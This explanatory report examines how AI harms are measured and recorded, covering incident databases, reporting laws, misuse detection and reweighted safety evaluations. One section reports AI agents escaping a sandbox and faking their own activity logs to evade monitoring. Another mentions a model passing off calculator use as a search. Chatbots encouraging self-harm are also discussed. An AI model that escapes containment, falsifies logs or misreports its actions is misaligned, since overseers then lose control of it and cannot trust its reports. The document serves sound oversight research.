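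Ordinary trials miss users who show signs of psychosis or mania because such users are rare. A trial with 1,000 randomly chosen users would have about an even chance of including nobody who showed these signs in a given week. If one such person did take part and had a bad experience, the average rating would hardly change.

OpenAI therefore also tests its models on difficult conversations chosen because they are likely to go wrong. In more than 1,000 of these conversations about self-harm and suicide, its automated grader rated the new version of GPT-5 as behaving as intended 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent. The remaining 9 percent should not be applied to the 1.2 million people in the table, because most real conversations are easier than these. The right answer is not always clear either, since clinicians who judged responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent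 of the time.

### People who never used the system

In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn photos of female classmates into fake nudes, which spread through messaging groups. The girls had never used the app, so they had not accepted its terms, could not adjust its settings, and would not have appeared in any survey of its users. The students who made the pictures might well have rated the app highly if it had asked them.

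A single photo would have shown what the app could do, even without mass use. With mass use, the app reached teenagers who had classmates' photos and a group chat. Jiao and colleagues suggest that such tools should verify that the person depicted has consented and otherwise refuse to produce the image. A responsible developer could test this safeguard before release, but a vendor that sells undressing as a feature has no reason to build it.

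A weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. The student had not chosen to use the system, and the armed police response turned an ordinary error into a serious one.

The number of false alarms also depends on how many images a system checks. Suppose a gun detector checks a million camera images a day across a school district, and its maker has tested it on 10,000 harmless images without a false alarm. By the 3/n rule, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 300 false alarms a day. The district would notice that immediately and switch the system off. But even a detector that is wrong only once in 10 million images will raise 18 false alarms in a 180-day school year. If students bring a gun to school twice that year and the system detects both, 18 of its 20 alarms will still be false.

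If a member of staff looks at each image first, most of the 18 false alarms should take only a minute to dismiss. If each alarm sends armed police straight to a student, the same detector causes 18 dangerous confrontations. Checking also delays the response to the two real guns, so the school has to weigh that delay against the confrontations, and a benchmark score for the detector isn't enough to decide between them.

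### What testing before release would have cost

Testing for several of these failures would have taken little time. If OpenAI had made a sycophancy test part of its release process, it could have run the test in about a day. Testing a companion app from a child's account takes an afternoon. A school can rehearse a false alarm by giving staff a picture of a bag of chips marked as a gun and watching whom they call. This drill doesn't require access to the model, but the detector's maker can't run it alone because each school may have a different procedure.

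Long conversations require more computation. Before each reply, a language model normally processes the whole conversation so far, so over K exchanges it processes K² messages in total, or 100 messages for ten exchanges and a million for 1,000. Developers can avoid much of this by storing earlier calculations, but the computation still grows faster than the conversation. Privacy also makes long conversations harder to study. Moore and colleagues removed names and other identifying details by hand from passages of up to 20 messages, but found that they could not do so reliably for much longer ones.

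Simulated users avoid the privacy problem. *SimAI* (2026) describes prolonged chats between 42 simulated vulnerable users and three leading models. The failures resembled those that psychologists had found by playing such users, so software may do some of this work on a large scale. The study does not establish whether the results hold for real people. A simulated user can act out growing dependence only in the way its designers expect.

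OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* says the company has also begun to simulate extended conversations about mental health. In May 2026, OpenAI reported a change that helps ChatGPT connect warning signs from different parts of a conversation or from separate conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says that safe responses improved by 50 percent in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. It doesn't give the starting rate, so the rise could be from 60 to 90 percent or from 20 to 30. Still, a developer can evidently test for at least some dangers that build up over time.

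A trial with real people would give better evidence about dependence, but it would be slow. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so a trial as long as the boy's use of Character.AI would have outlasted four of them. A trial would also need about 143,000 randomly chosen users to include 100 who show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Researchers could recruit patients through clinics instead, but few ethics committees would let them give such patients a chatbot that might reinforce their delusions.

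The remaining option is to release an update to a small share of users first. If OpenAI gave an update to 1 percent of 800 million users, the group would include about 5,600 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, enough to compare with similar users of the old version. But those people would be in a test they hadn't agreed to. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an opt-in phase before release. Those volunteers would have consented, but they may differ from the people the update is most likely to harm.

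## Which harms get recorded

An AI system can harm people for years without anyone adding a case to a database. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, set out six filters that a harm has to pass first:

1. Detection: someone is able to notice the harm.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as an AI failure.
3. Recording: someone makes a record of it, and the record survives.
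4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

### Two harms and six filters

A harm is most likely to be recorded if it is sudden, dramatic and obviously about AI, and if the victim speaks English and has the means to complain. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an American chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral and forces the company to make a statement. At the other extreme, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people from certain postcodes. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

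The table follows both cases through the filters. The pass rates are invented, because nobody has measured them. Each rate applies only to cases that passed the filters above it, so multiplying the six rates gives the chance of passing every filter, which is the recording probability r in the simple model.

| Filter | Viral chatbot scandal | Biased credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 95% | 20% |
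| Attribution | 95% | 20% |
| Recording | 95% | 50% |
| Disclosure | 90% | 5% |
| Capture | 80% | 30% |
| Scope | 90% | 80% |
| All six | 56% | 0.024% |

The scandal has a better than even chance of getting an entry, while the credit model has about one chance in 4,200. If a database held one case of each, the most likely totals at these rates would be about two scandals and 4,200 biased credit models, even though the two would look equally common in the database. Better editing would not help much. If the editors doubled their coverage of foreign news and the capture rate for credit models rose to 60 percent, the scandal would still be more than 1,100 times as likely to get an entry.

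Researchers have measured how often people report a few related problems. Mengesha and colleagues cite surveys from 2005 to 2017 in which only about 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private consumer organisation.

Fraud can also be hard to attribute to AI, because someone cheated by a cloned voice may not know that the voice was artificial. The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, and about 4,400 of them mentioned AI. But about 62,000 concerned a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. AI may therefore have played a part in anywhere from 6 percent to more than 85 percent of these frauds.

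Which incidents firms disclose can distort even professional statistics. The telecoms company Verizon publishes yearly figures on security incidents and on breaches, the incidents in which an outsider obtained data. In the year to October 2025, breaches made up about 34 percent of recorded incidents at financial firms, but about 96 percent at those with 1,000 or more employees. Mengesha and colleagues think large firms deal with failed attacks internally and call in the investigators who supply Verizon's data mainly when an attack has succeeded, so the higher share probably doesn't mean these firms are worse at stopping attackers.

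### How the two main databases work

The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues examined it. It relies on people to send in articles. Most submit something they happened to read, though a few run keyword searches or use translation software to cover foreign news. Of 5,866 submissions, 4,932 (84 percent) came from 123 named contributors. Human editors then decide what to include.

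A small group of people therefore has a large influence on the record. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 of the database's incidents and found that a handful of contributors had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted one. The most prolific were current or former editors. Seven incidents involved ShotSpotter, which police use to locate gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues warn that the apparent focus on policing could result from the sampling, because a small team of editors submitted many of these reports.

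The number of articles attached to an incident is also a poor measure of public interest. One prolific contributor told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting, or when they ran out of time.

Journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories, and the database's articles come almost entirely from English-language media. The database is also likely to lack harms that nobody has yet investigated or described clearly. Richards and colleagues conclude that it can't be used to map the underlying incidents, and they use it instead to compare how companies, victims and lawmakers react.

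Victims' families can do a lot to get a case recorded, as they did over the fake nudes at a New Jersey high school. The police had recovered no images, which could easily have ended the matter. But parents wrote to one another, organised meetings and demanded a response from the school. The local council then acknowledged the case publicly, and British newspapers began to cover it. If the parents had had less time or confidence, the same harm might never have been recorded.

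The OECD's monitor is far larger, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, because software compiles it. A news platform supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or neither. The software works with a rolling four-day window, so it may treat articles that appear more than four days apart as covering separate events. A death in March, a lawsuit over it in June and a settlement in January could be recorded as three incidents. The monitor also picks up articles about general trends rather than particular events.

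The effect on counts can be large. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. Four people were harmed in those three cases.

### Why a count of incidents can rise

As in the simple model, the number of entries is the product of use, harm per use and the probability that a harm is recorded, so a rise in any of them can raise the count. If use of a chatbot triples, harm per use halves, and the share of cases the press covers rises by a third, the number of entries will double even though the chatbot has become safer to use.

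Mengesha and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database for cases involving chatbots and self-harm, and found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Because one entry can cover many victims, they had a language model estimate the number of harms in each. The estimated total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

Almost all of that increase came from two of the 12 entries. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. Six entries were about individual people. Another three were safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give harmful answers, although the editors normally exclude demonstrations that hurt nobody. Failures found by researchers can therefore end up in the field record and make the two records look more alike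 than they are.

The OpenAI entry also shows how openness can count against a company. OpenAI added thousands of harms to the industry's 2025 record by publishing an estimate. By May 2026, Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot, so harms to Gemini users could not be counted in the same way.

### Separating harm from exposure

To find out whether chatbots had become more dangerous, Mengesha and colleagues estimated harm and exposure separately. Their method starts with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. Here, they asked in how many conversations American users sought support about suicide or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage it.

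No source gave either number directly, so they estimated the number of Americans using chatbots each week from OpenAI's user figures and its share of web traffic. They assumed that 0.15 percent of these people had such a conversation each week, OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT, and applied the failure rates from OpenAI's own tests to every chatbot.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
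| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

Total harm rose, but harm per conversation fell. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating". They call it "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure both rise, "receding" if both fall, and "concentrating" if fewer people are exposed but each exposure does more harm.

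They then tested how far errors in the estimates could change the answer. They drew many random combinations, letting the harm figures be wrong by a factor of about two and the exposure figures by about 1.5. This gave a weight of 59 percent to mitigating, 10 percent to escalating and 32 percent to no clear classification.

The 4 million figure is probably too high, because OpenAI measured its failure rates on conversations chosen for their difficulty. The conclusion that chatbots became safer also depends almost entirely on those laboratory tests. The database of real-world incidents contributed very little, since even its highest total is less than 3 percent of the estimated harm.

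Comparing whole years also hides a turning point in August 2025. The study assumes that 60 percent of the conversations went badly until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. From January 2024 to December 2025, the number of Americans using chatbots each week grew about sevenfold, from about 34 million to 243 million. Under the study's assumptions, there were about as many harmful conversations in the last month of that period as in the first.

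Trends have an advantage over totals because a constant bias cancels out. If a database records 1 percent of cases every year and its entries rise from 20 to 30, the number of cases has risen by half, which we can calculate without knowing the percentage. But if a famous lawsuit makes journalists more alert and the share recorded rises to 2 percent in the second year, the true number of cases has fallen from 2,000 to 1,500.

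### Why companies avoid writing harm down

The companies that run AI systems could fill many of the gaps, since they have the logs and the engineers to interpret them. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, expected them to contribute. But in June he wrote in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that eight years of work had not produced the shared system of records he had hoped for, and he offered a legal explanation.

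Someone who sues for damages has to show that they were harmed. An incident report describes a harm, and a good one also explains what caused it. The victim's lawyers may be able to obtain that report through discovery, the process in which each side must hand over relevant documents. A company that investigates its failures honestly could therefore produce evidence that is used against it.

The risk has grown recently. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction. The verdict could affect about 2,000 similar lawsuits. McGregor expects courts to also treat AI systems as products that can be defective.

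Companies still collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws, which don't describe anything as a harm. He advises them to gather incidents internally and have their lawyers turn these into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. This could make products safer, but it would not add the incidents to the public record. A company might tell an engineer to make the chatbot end certain conversations earlier, while outsiders never learn what happened to the user whose case led to the change.

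McGregor's explanation comes from experience and is hard to test, because unwritten reports leave no evidence, but the public record is consistent with it. The AI Incident Database invites developers and the organisations that use their systems to respond to incidents, and by March 2025 its editors had labelled 163 articles as responses. Richards and colleagues found that only 3 percent of these were official responses. Most of the rest were reactions from other people or remarks that journalists had obtained. In the official responses, companies promised improvement without saying what they had learned. Fear of lawsuits could explain this, but so could indifference.

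Several proposals would make it less risky for companies to report harms honestly. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on one NASA runs for aviation, along with compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. They also want insurers to pool their policyholders' data. Anonymity would reduce the legal risk, but it would make it harder to check reports or notice when two describe the same event.

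McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, because they already have systems for sharing information about software flaws and face less political resistance in that area. This may be the only practical way to start, but it would improve records of attacks on AI systems, which researchers already study heavily, before records of harm from biased credit models.

### What the law requires

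Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws that require reports of AI incidents specifically. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
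| Who must report | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems; providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| What they report | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| Who receives the report | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
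| What the public gets | No required publication | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |

The European law covers the most systems, including many that are not frontier systems. But Mengesha and colleagues say its definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious, and no authority is required to combine the reports.

The American laws apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

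- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

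A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute, in a single event, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The event must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four definitions but sets a shorter deadline. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred, while California gives them 15 days from discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states allow only 24 hours. Both also exempt the reports from public records laws, so researchers can't request them.

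Hardly any of the field failures in the incident databases would meet these definitions. One person's suicide to which a chatbot contributed would probably not qualify, because too few people died and the developer had not lost control of the model. The fake nudes in New Jersey and the case of the student whom police handcuffed over a bag of chips probably would not qualify either. Even if such a law were perfectly enforced, it would add little to the record of everyday harm.

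Open models create another gap in reporting. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that a developer often can't see what happens after someone downloads its model. They want reporting to cover everyone involved in supplying and running a system. They also argue that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports less burdensome to file.

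### Below California's threshold

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was an early test of the California law. On August 10, a senior official at the state's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local (2026) reported. A spokesperson for the office later said the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

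KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons why the law did not cover the escape. The first is that nobody had died or been injured and the damage was not catastrophic. The second is that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running at the time.

The exclusion is narrower than that. It applies only to deception of the developer in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception, whereas OpenAI's exercise was designed to measure hacking. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like a way to get around monitoring. METR published this in late August, after the hearing. The breach might therefore have come closer to the threshold than officials knew, but OpenAI would have had to report it only if the deception showed a materially greater risk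 of catastrophe.

An earlier version of the bill might have covered the case more clearly. A California State Senate press release on that version listed major cyberattacks and loss of control among the incidents companies would have to report. Legislators then limited some categories to events that result in harm, according to a California Legislature analysis. That change excluded many near misses, which are often the least harmful warnings to learn from.

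According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the similar break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed did not trigger the law either. OpenAI told the EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but GovAI points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers share the lessons with one another.

California may change its approach. In September, the governor ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). GovAI wants the rules to cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. But agreeing on definitions could take a while. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition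 of a reportable incident four years later.

Until the threshold changes, an empty official record will be hard to interpret. If California's first yearly summary contains no incidents, developers may have had none, had only incidents below the threshold, or failed to report those that met it. The chair of the committee that held the August hearing said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

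### Misuse that companies detect

Developers' voluntary reports on misuse have a different bias, because the number of cases depends on how hard the company looks. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters use a chatbot and the company catches 5 percent of them, so it reports 50 cases. The next year, the number of fraudsters falls to 800, but the company hires more investigators and catches 20 percent, so it reports 160. A competitor with no investigators would report no cases, even if just as many fraudsters used its chatbot.

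Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 confirmed offenders its staff had identified over 12 months. The typical offender had sought help with about 15 hacking techniques. Someone who asks about 15 techniques is probably easier to notice than someone who asks about one, so the typical number might be lower if the data included offenders Anthropic didn't catch.

Several of the summer's break-ins likewise became known only after people looked for them. In July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that models had escaped containment, and KQED warned that other companies' silence did not prove they had no such cases. Meta disclosed one soon afterwards.

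A company could make its misuse reports more useful by publishing how many accounts it reviewed and how it chose them. It could also have staff set up 100 fake fraud accounts, without telling the investigators, and count how many the investigators caught. If they caught 20, the detection rate for that kind of fraud would be roughly 20 percent, so catching 160 real offenders would suggest there were about 800 in total. That estimate would be too low if real fraudsters were better at hiding than the staff.

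### What incident data can support

A single well-documented incident can prove that a kind of failure happens in real use, however many tests fail to find it. But many entries in the databases rest on allegations, so they show only that someone has made a credible claim.

Databases can also give a lower bound on the number of harms if someone removes the duplicates and checks the estimates. For deepfake investment scams in 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found 21 entries in the AI Incident Database, covering between 23 and 970,166 harms. The lower figure is a conservative minimum, but the upper one depends on how a language model read a few articles about large numbers of victims.

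Some trends are reliable, especially where the law makes recording consistent. Since 2021, American regulators have required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Relevant reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Reported crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The 2025 mileage is partly extrapolated, and two companies may report the same crash, but these errors are probably too small to reverse the trend.

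Without such a rule, two sources can disagree even about whether a harm is increasing. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two wrongful arrests due to facial recognition in each of 2022, 2023 and 2024. A search of the AI Incident Database suggested six in 2022 and between 15 and 71 in 2024. Mengesha and colleagues declined to say whether police use of the technology was becoming more or less dangerous.

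Incident counts can't show which of two harms is more common unless both are about equally likely to be recorded, and a count of zero is poor evidence that a harm is absent. At the invented rates above, the most likely count for biased credit models would be zero even if there were 1,000 of them.

Epidemiologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many cases are missing from incomplete lists. Suppose one database lists 60 cases of a harm, another lists 40, and 20 appear in both. The first database has half of the second one's cases. If the two are independent, it probably has about half of all cases, so the total would be about 120. But the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both depend on the news. Cases that make headlines are likely to appear in both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

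Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data for harms too private for people to report, such as a bad conversation about suicide, and for harms so widespread that individual reports add little, such as sexual deepfakes. An anonymous survey of 5,000 students could estimate how many have been targets of fake nudes, including those who never told a parent or teacher.

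## How to reweight an evaluation portfolio

An evaluation portfolio is the set of tests that a developer or evaluator runs, with the effort given to each. The overall failure rate depends on the mix of tests, so if most are jailbreak attempts, it will be high even when hardly any users attempt one. Reweighting adjusts the results for how often each situation comes up in real use and how much harm a failure does there. The same figures for frequency and harm can then guide the next round of testing.

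### What current tests cover

Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, reported that 85.6 percent of safety evaluations looked at what a model can do or produce, 9.1 percent at how people interact with it, and 5.3 percent at its effects on society. These figures come from *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), which counted every evaluation its authors and reviewers knew had been applied to a generative AI system. It found 83 evaluations of how models represent groups of people, 60 of which covered only text. It found four evaluations of audio and none of video. The figures give equal weight to a benchmark that every developer runs and one that nobody has used since its publication.

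Later reviews sort tests differently, so they can't update those shares directly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 test for risks that researchers already understand, using triggers chosen in advance, 33 search for new variants of such risks, and only two look for behaviour that nobody had predicted. Of the 210, 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. The rest can supply a failure rate for reweighting but not a harm weight.

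*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) matched benchmark questions to four risks named in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Harmful manipulation accounted for 88.2 percent of the coverage; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for 1.7 percent; cyber offence for 0.8 percent; and loss of control for 0.4 percent. Manipulation's share was so high almost entirely because the paper counted questions about hallucination and bias as tests of components of manipulation. The figure therefore doesn't show that manipulation needs no more tests.

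Tests of AI agents also have gaps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks. Nine mainly test how several agents behave together, all in sandboxes with limited tools. None tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions when software summarises a long history to save space.

Who does the testing also affects what the public learns. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored reports on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a detailed one. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of that gap arises because the researchers found many of the outside evaluations by searching for work on each subject, while a developer's report scored zero on every subject it left out. The study excluded effects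 on people and society, so it doesn't show whether the 5.3 percent has grown.

### The procedure

Reweighting has five steps:

1. Divide use into strata, which are groups of situations where failures have similar causes and consequences. Each occasion of use belongs to exactly one stratum.
2. Estimate each stratum's share of use, W, and the average harm of a failure there, h.
3. Test the system on realistic cases from each stratum and record the failure rate, p.
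4. Combine the results by importance weighting.
5. Divide the next round of tests according to what the results show.

Evaluators can define strata by type of user as well as by subject. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that safety depends on who is using a system and for what purpose, which most tests ignore. Some harms also call for a unit other than the chat. For an app that undresses people in photos, the strata would have to reflect who is in the picture, because the person harmed never opens the app.

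Third, testers should test the product that people use. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that a model's output depends on how people access the model and whether it can search the web, yet most benchmarks access models in a way that ordinary users rarely do.

For strata numbered i, the weighted results are

failure rate in use: Σ Wᵢpᵢ

expected harm per use: Σ Wᵢhᵢpᵢ

The harm weight h combines the chance that a failure hurts someone with the severity of the injury. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) keeps these factors separate because a company can change the chance of injury without changing the model. For example, a school can lower it by having staff check its gun detector's alarms before anyone calls the police.

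Choosing how many tests to run in each stratum is a question of precision. With nᵢ tests in stratum i, the variance of the harm estimate is

Σ (Wᵢhᵢ)² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / nᵢ

For a fixed total number of tests, the variance is smallest when

nᵢ is proportional to Wᵢ × hᵢ × √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

The square root is the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail result. Statisticians call this rule Neyman allocation. Adding one test to a stratum reduces the variance by about (Wᵢhᵢ)²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ². The best split makes this reduction equal in every stratum, because otherwise moving a test to a stratum with a larger reduction would improve the estimate. When tests differ in cost, the rule also divides by the square root of the cost per test. The rule needs failure rates that nobody has measured yet, so testers start with a small pilot in every stratum.

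### An example with three kinds of chat

The figures in this example are hypothetical. A chatbot has ordinary chats, chats with vulnerable users, and adversarial chats, in which someone tries to get dangerous help. Harm weights are relative to a failure in an ordinary chat, which has a weight of 1.

| | Ordinary | Vulnerable user | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use (W) | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
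| Failure rate (p) | 0.2% | 2% | 30% |
| Share of failures in equal-sized test sets | 0.6% | 6% | 93% |
| Share of failures in use | 44% | 49% | 7% |
| Harm per failure (h) | 1 | 20 | 50 |
| Share of harm in use | 3% | 70% | 27% |
| Best split of tests | 12% | 81% | 7% |

If the testers run 1,000 tests of each kind, they will see about 322 failures in 3,000 tests, a rate of 10.7 percent. Importance weighting corrects this rate by multiplying each result by its kind's share of use divided by that kind's share of the tests. An ordinary test then counts 2.7 times and an adversarial test 0.003 times, and the failure rate falls to 0.41 percent.

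The weights can change which repair looks best. Suppose engineers have time to halve either adversarial failures or failures with vulnerable users. In the unweighted tests, the first repair lowers the failure rate from 10.7 to 5.7 percent, and the second lowers it only to 10.4 percent. With the harm weights, the second repair prevents 2.6 times as much harm as the first.

The best split also requires fewer tests. If the testers divide 3,000 tests equally, the standard error of their harm estimate is 16 percent of its value. The best split reduces this to 11 percent with the same number of tests, and it needs only about 1,470 tests to match the equal split's precision. If the testers instead draw 3,000 chats at random from real use, as in operational testing, the standard error is 37 percent, because the sample contains only about 300 chats with vulnerable users and three adversarial ones.

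The rule is designed to measure known failures but can be poor at finding new ones. It assigns only about 354 of the 3,000 tests to ordinary chats, and there is roughly an even chance that those tests will show no failures. Some of the budget therefore has to go to open-ended searching. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar division, with red teaming to identify failures and field testing to measure how common they are in regular use. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) suggests judging the search by how quickly it finds kinds of harm that nobody had catalogued.

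### Changing one weight

Nobody has measured whether a failure with a vulnerable user is five or 20 times as bad as an ordinary one. The table shows the effect of changing one harm weight. Each cell gives the percentages for ordinary, vulnerable-user and adversarial chats, in that order.

| Harm weights | Share of harm | Best split of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 / 70 / 27 | 12 / 81 / 7 |
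| Vulnerable user 5 instead of 20 | 7 / 37 / 56 | 30 / 52 / 17 |
| Adversarial 500 instead of 50 | 1 / 21 / 78 | 7 / 51 / 42 |
| Adversarial 5,000 instead of 50 | 0.1 / 3 / 97 | 2 / 11 / 88 |

The choice between the two repairs is just as sensitive to the harm weights. If the weight for vulnerable users is below about 7.6, halving adversarial failures is the better option. An error in a stratum's share matters as much as an error in its harm weight, because the formula multiplies the two.

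Some conclusions don't depend on the disputed weights. Ordinary chats, for example, never account for more than 7 percent of the harm in the table, so engineers could safely leave them until last. An evaluator who reports results for a range of weights can show which decisions those weights would change.

A published example shows how much a small mistake can change the result. Yu and colleagues took the share of harmful requests that Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, did not refuse and multiplied it by how common such requests were in WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. The last column here shows the result recalculated from their figures.

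| Category | Requests refused | Share of WildChat queries | Requests not refused, per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

The paper itself gives about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, which are the results when the two shares are swapped. If the printed shares are correct, the paper ranks the two categories in the wrong order. The calculation also leaves out severity. For self-harm to matter as much as sexual content, a bad answer about self-harm would have to do about 820 times as much damage as a bad answer about sexual content.

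### Tests built from real traffic

The most direct way to estimate each stratum's share of use is a usage study, in which a developer sorts a sample of its logs by subject or type of user. Sorting errors have the largest effect on estimates for small strata, such as OpenAI's estimate of users who show signs of psychosis or mania. A group's share of users can also differ from its share of messages. If 1 percent of users are in crisis and each sends ten times as many messages as other users do, they send about 9 percent of all messages.

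OpenAI also builds tests from its traffic, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The team takes a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removes identifying details, and cuts each conversation off after a user's message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply, and another model grades it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool or producing sexual content that breaks the rules. Because the sample is random, common situations count for more than rare ones. After the release, the team measures the same rates in live traffic to check the forecast.

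OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested this method on releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

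The method did less well against the assumption that each rate would match the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, it came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its overall score was no better. Its advantage was in the 11 categories where the rate had changed substantially, and it came closer in 8 of them. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame differences between the test setup and the live product, and estimate that without those differences their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

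Using real conversations also makes it harder for models to recognise tests. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent of conventional evaluations.

The sample leaves out business customers, chats with attached files, users who don't let OpenAI train on their data, and temporary chats. Someone who wants to discuss suicide or plan a fraud may be especially likely to choose a temporary chat, and if so, the sample underrepresents the vulnerable and adversarial strata. The method also generates only one new reply per conversation, so it can't show dependence building over months.

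### Incidents turned into tests

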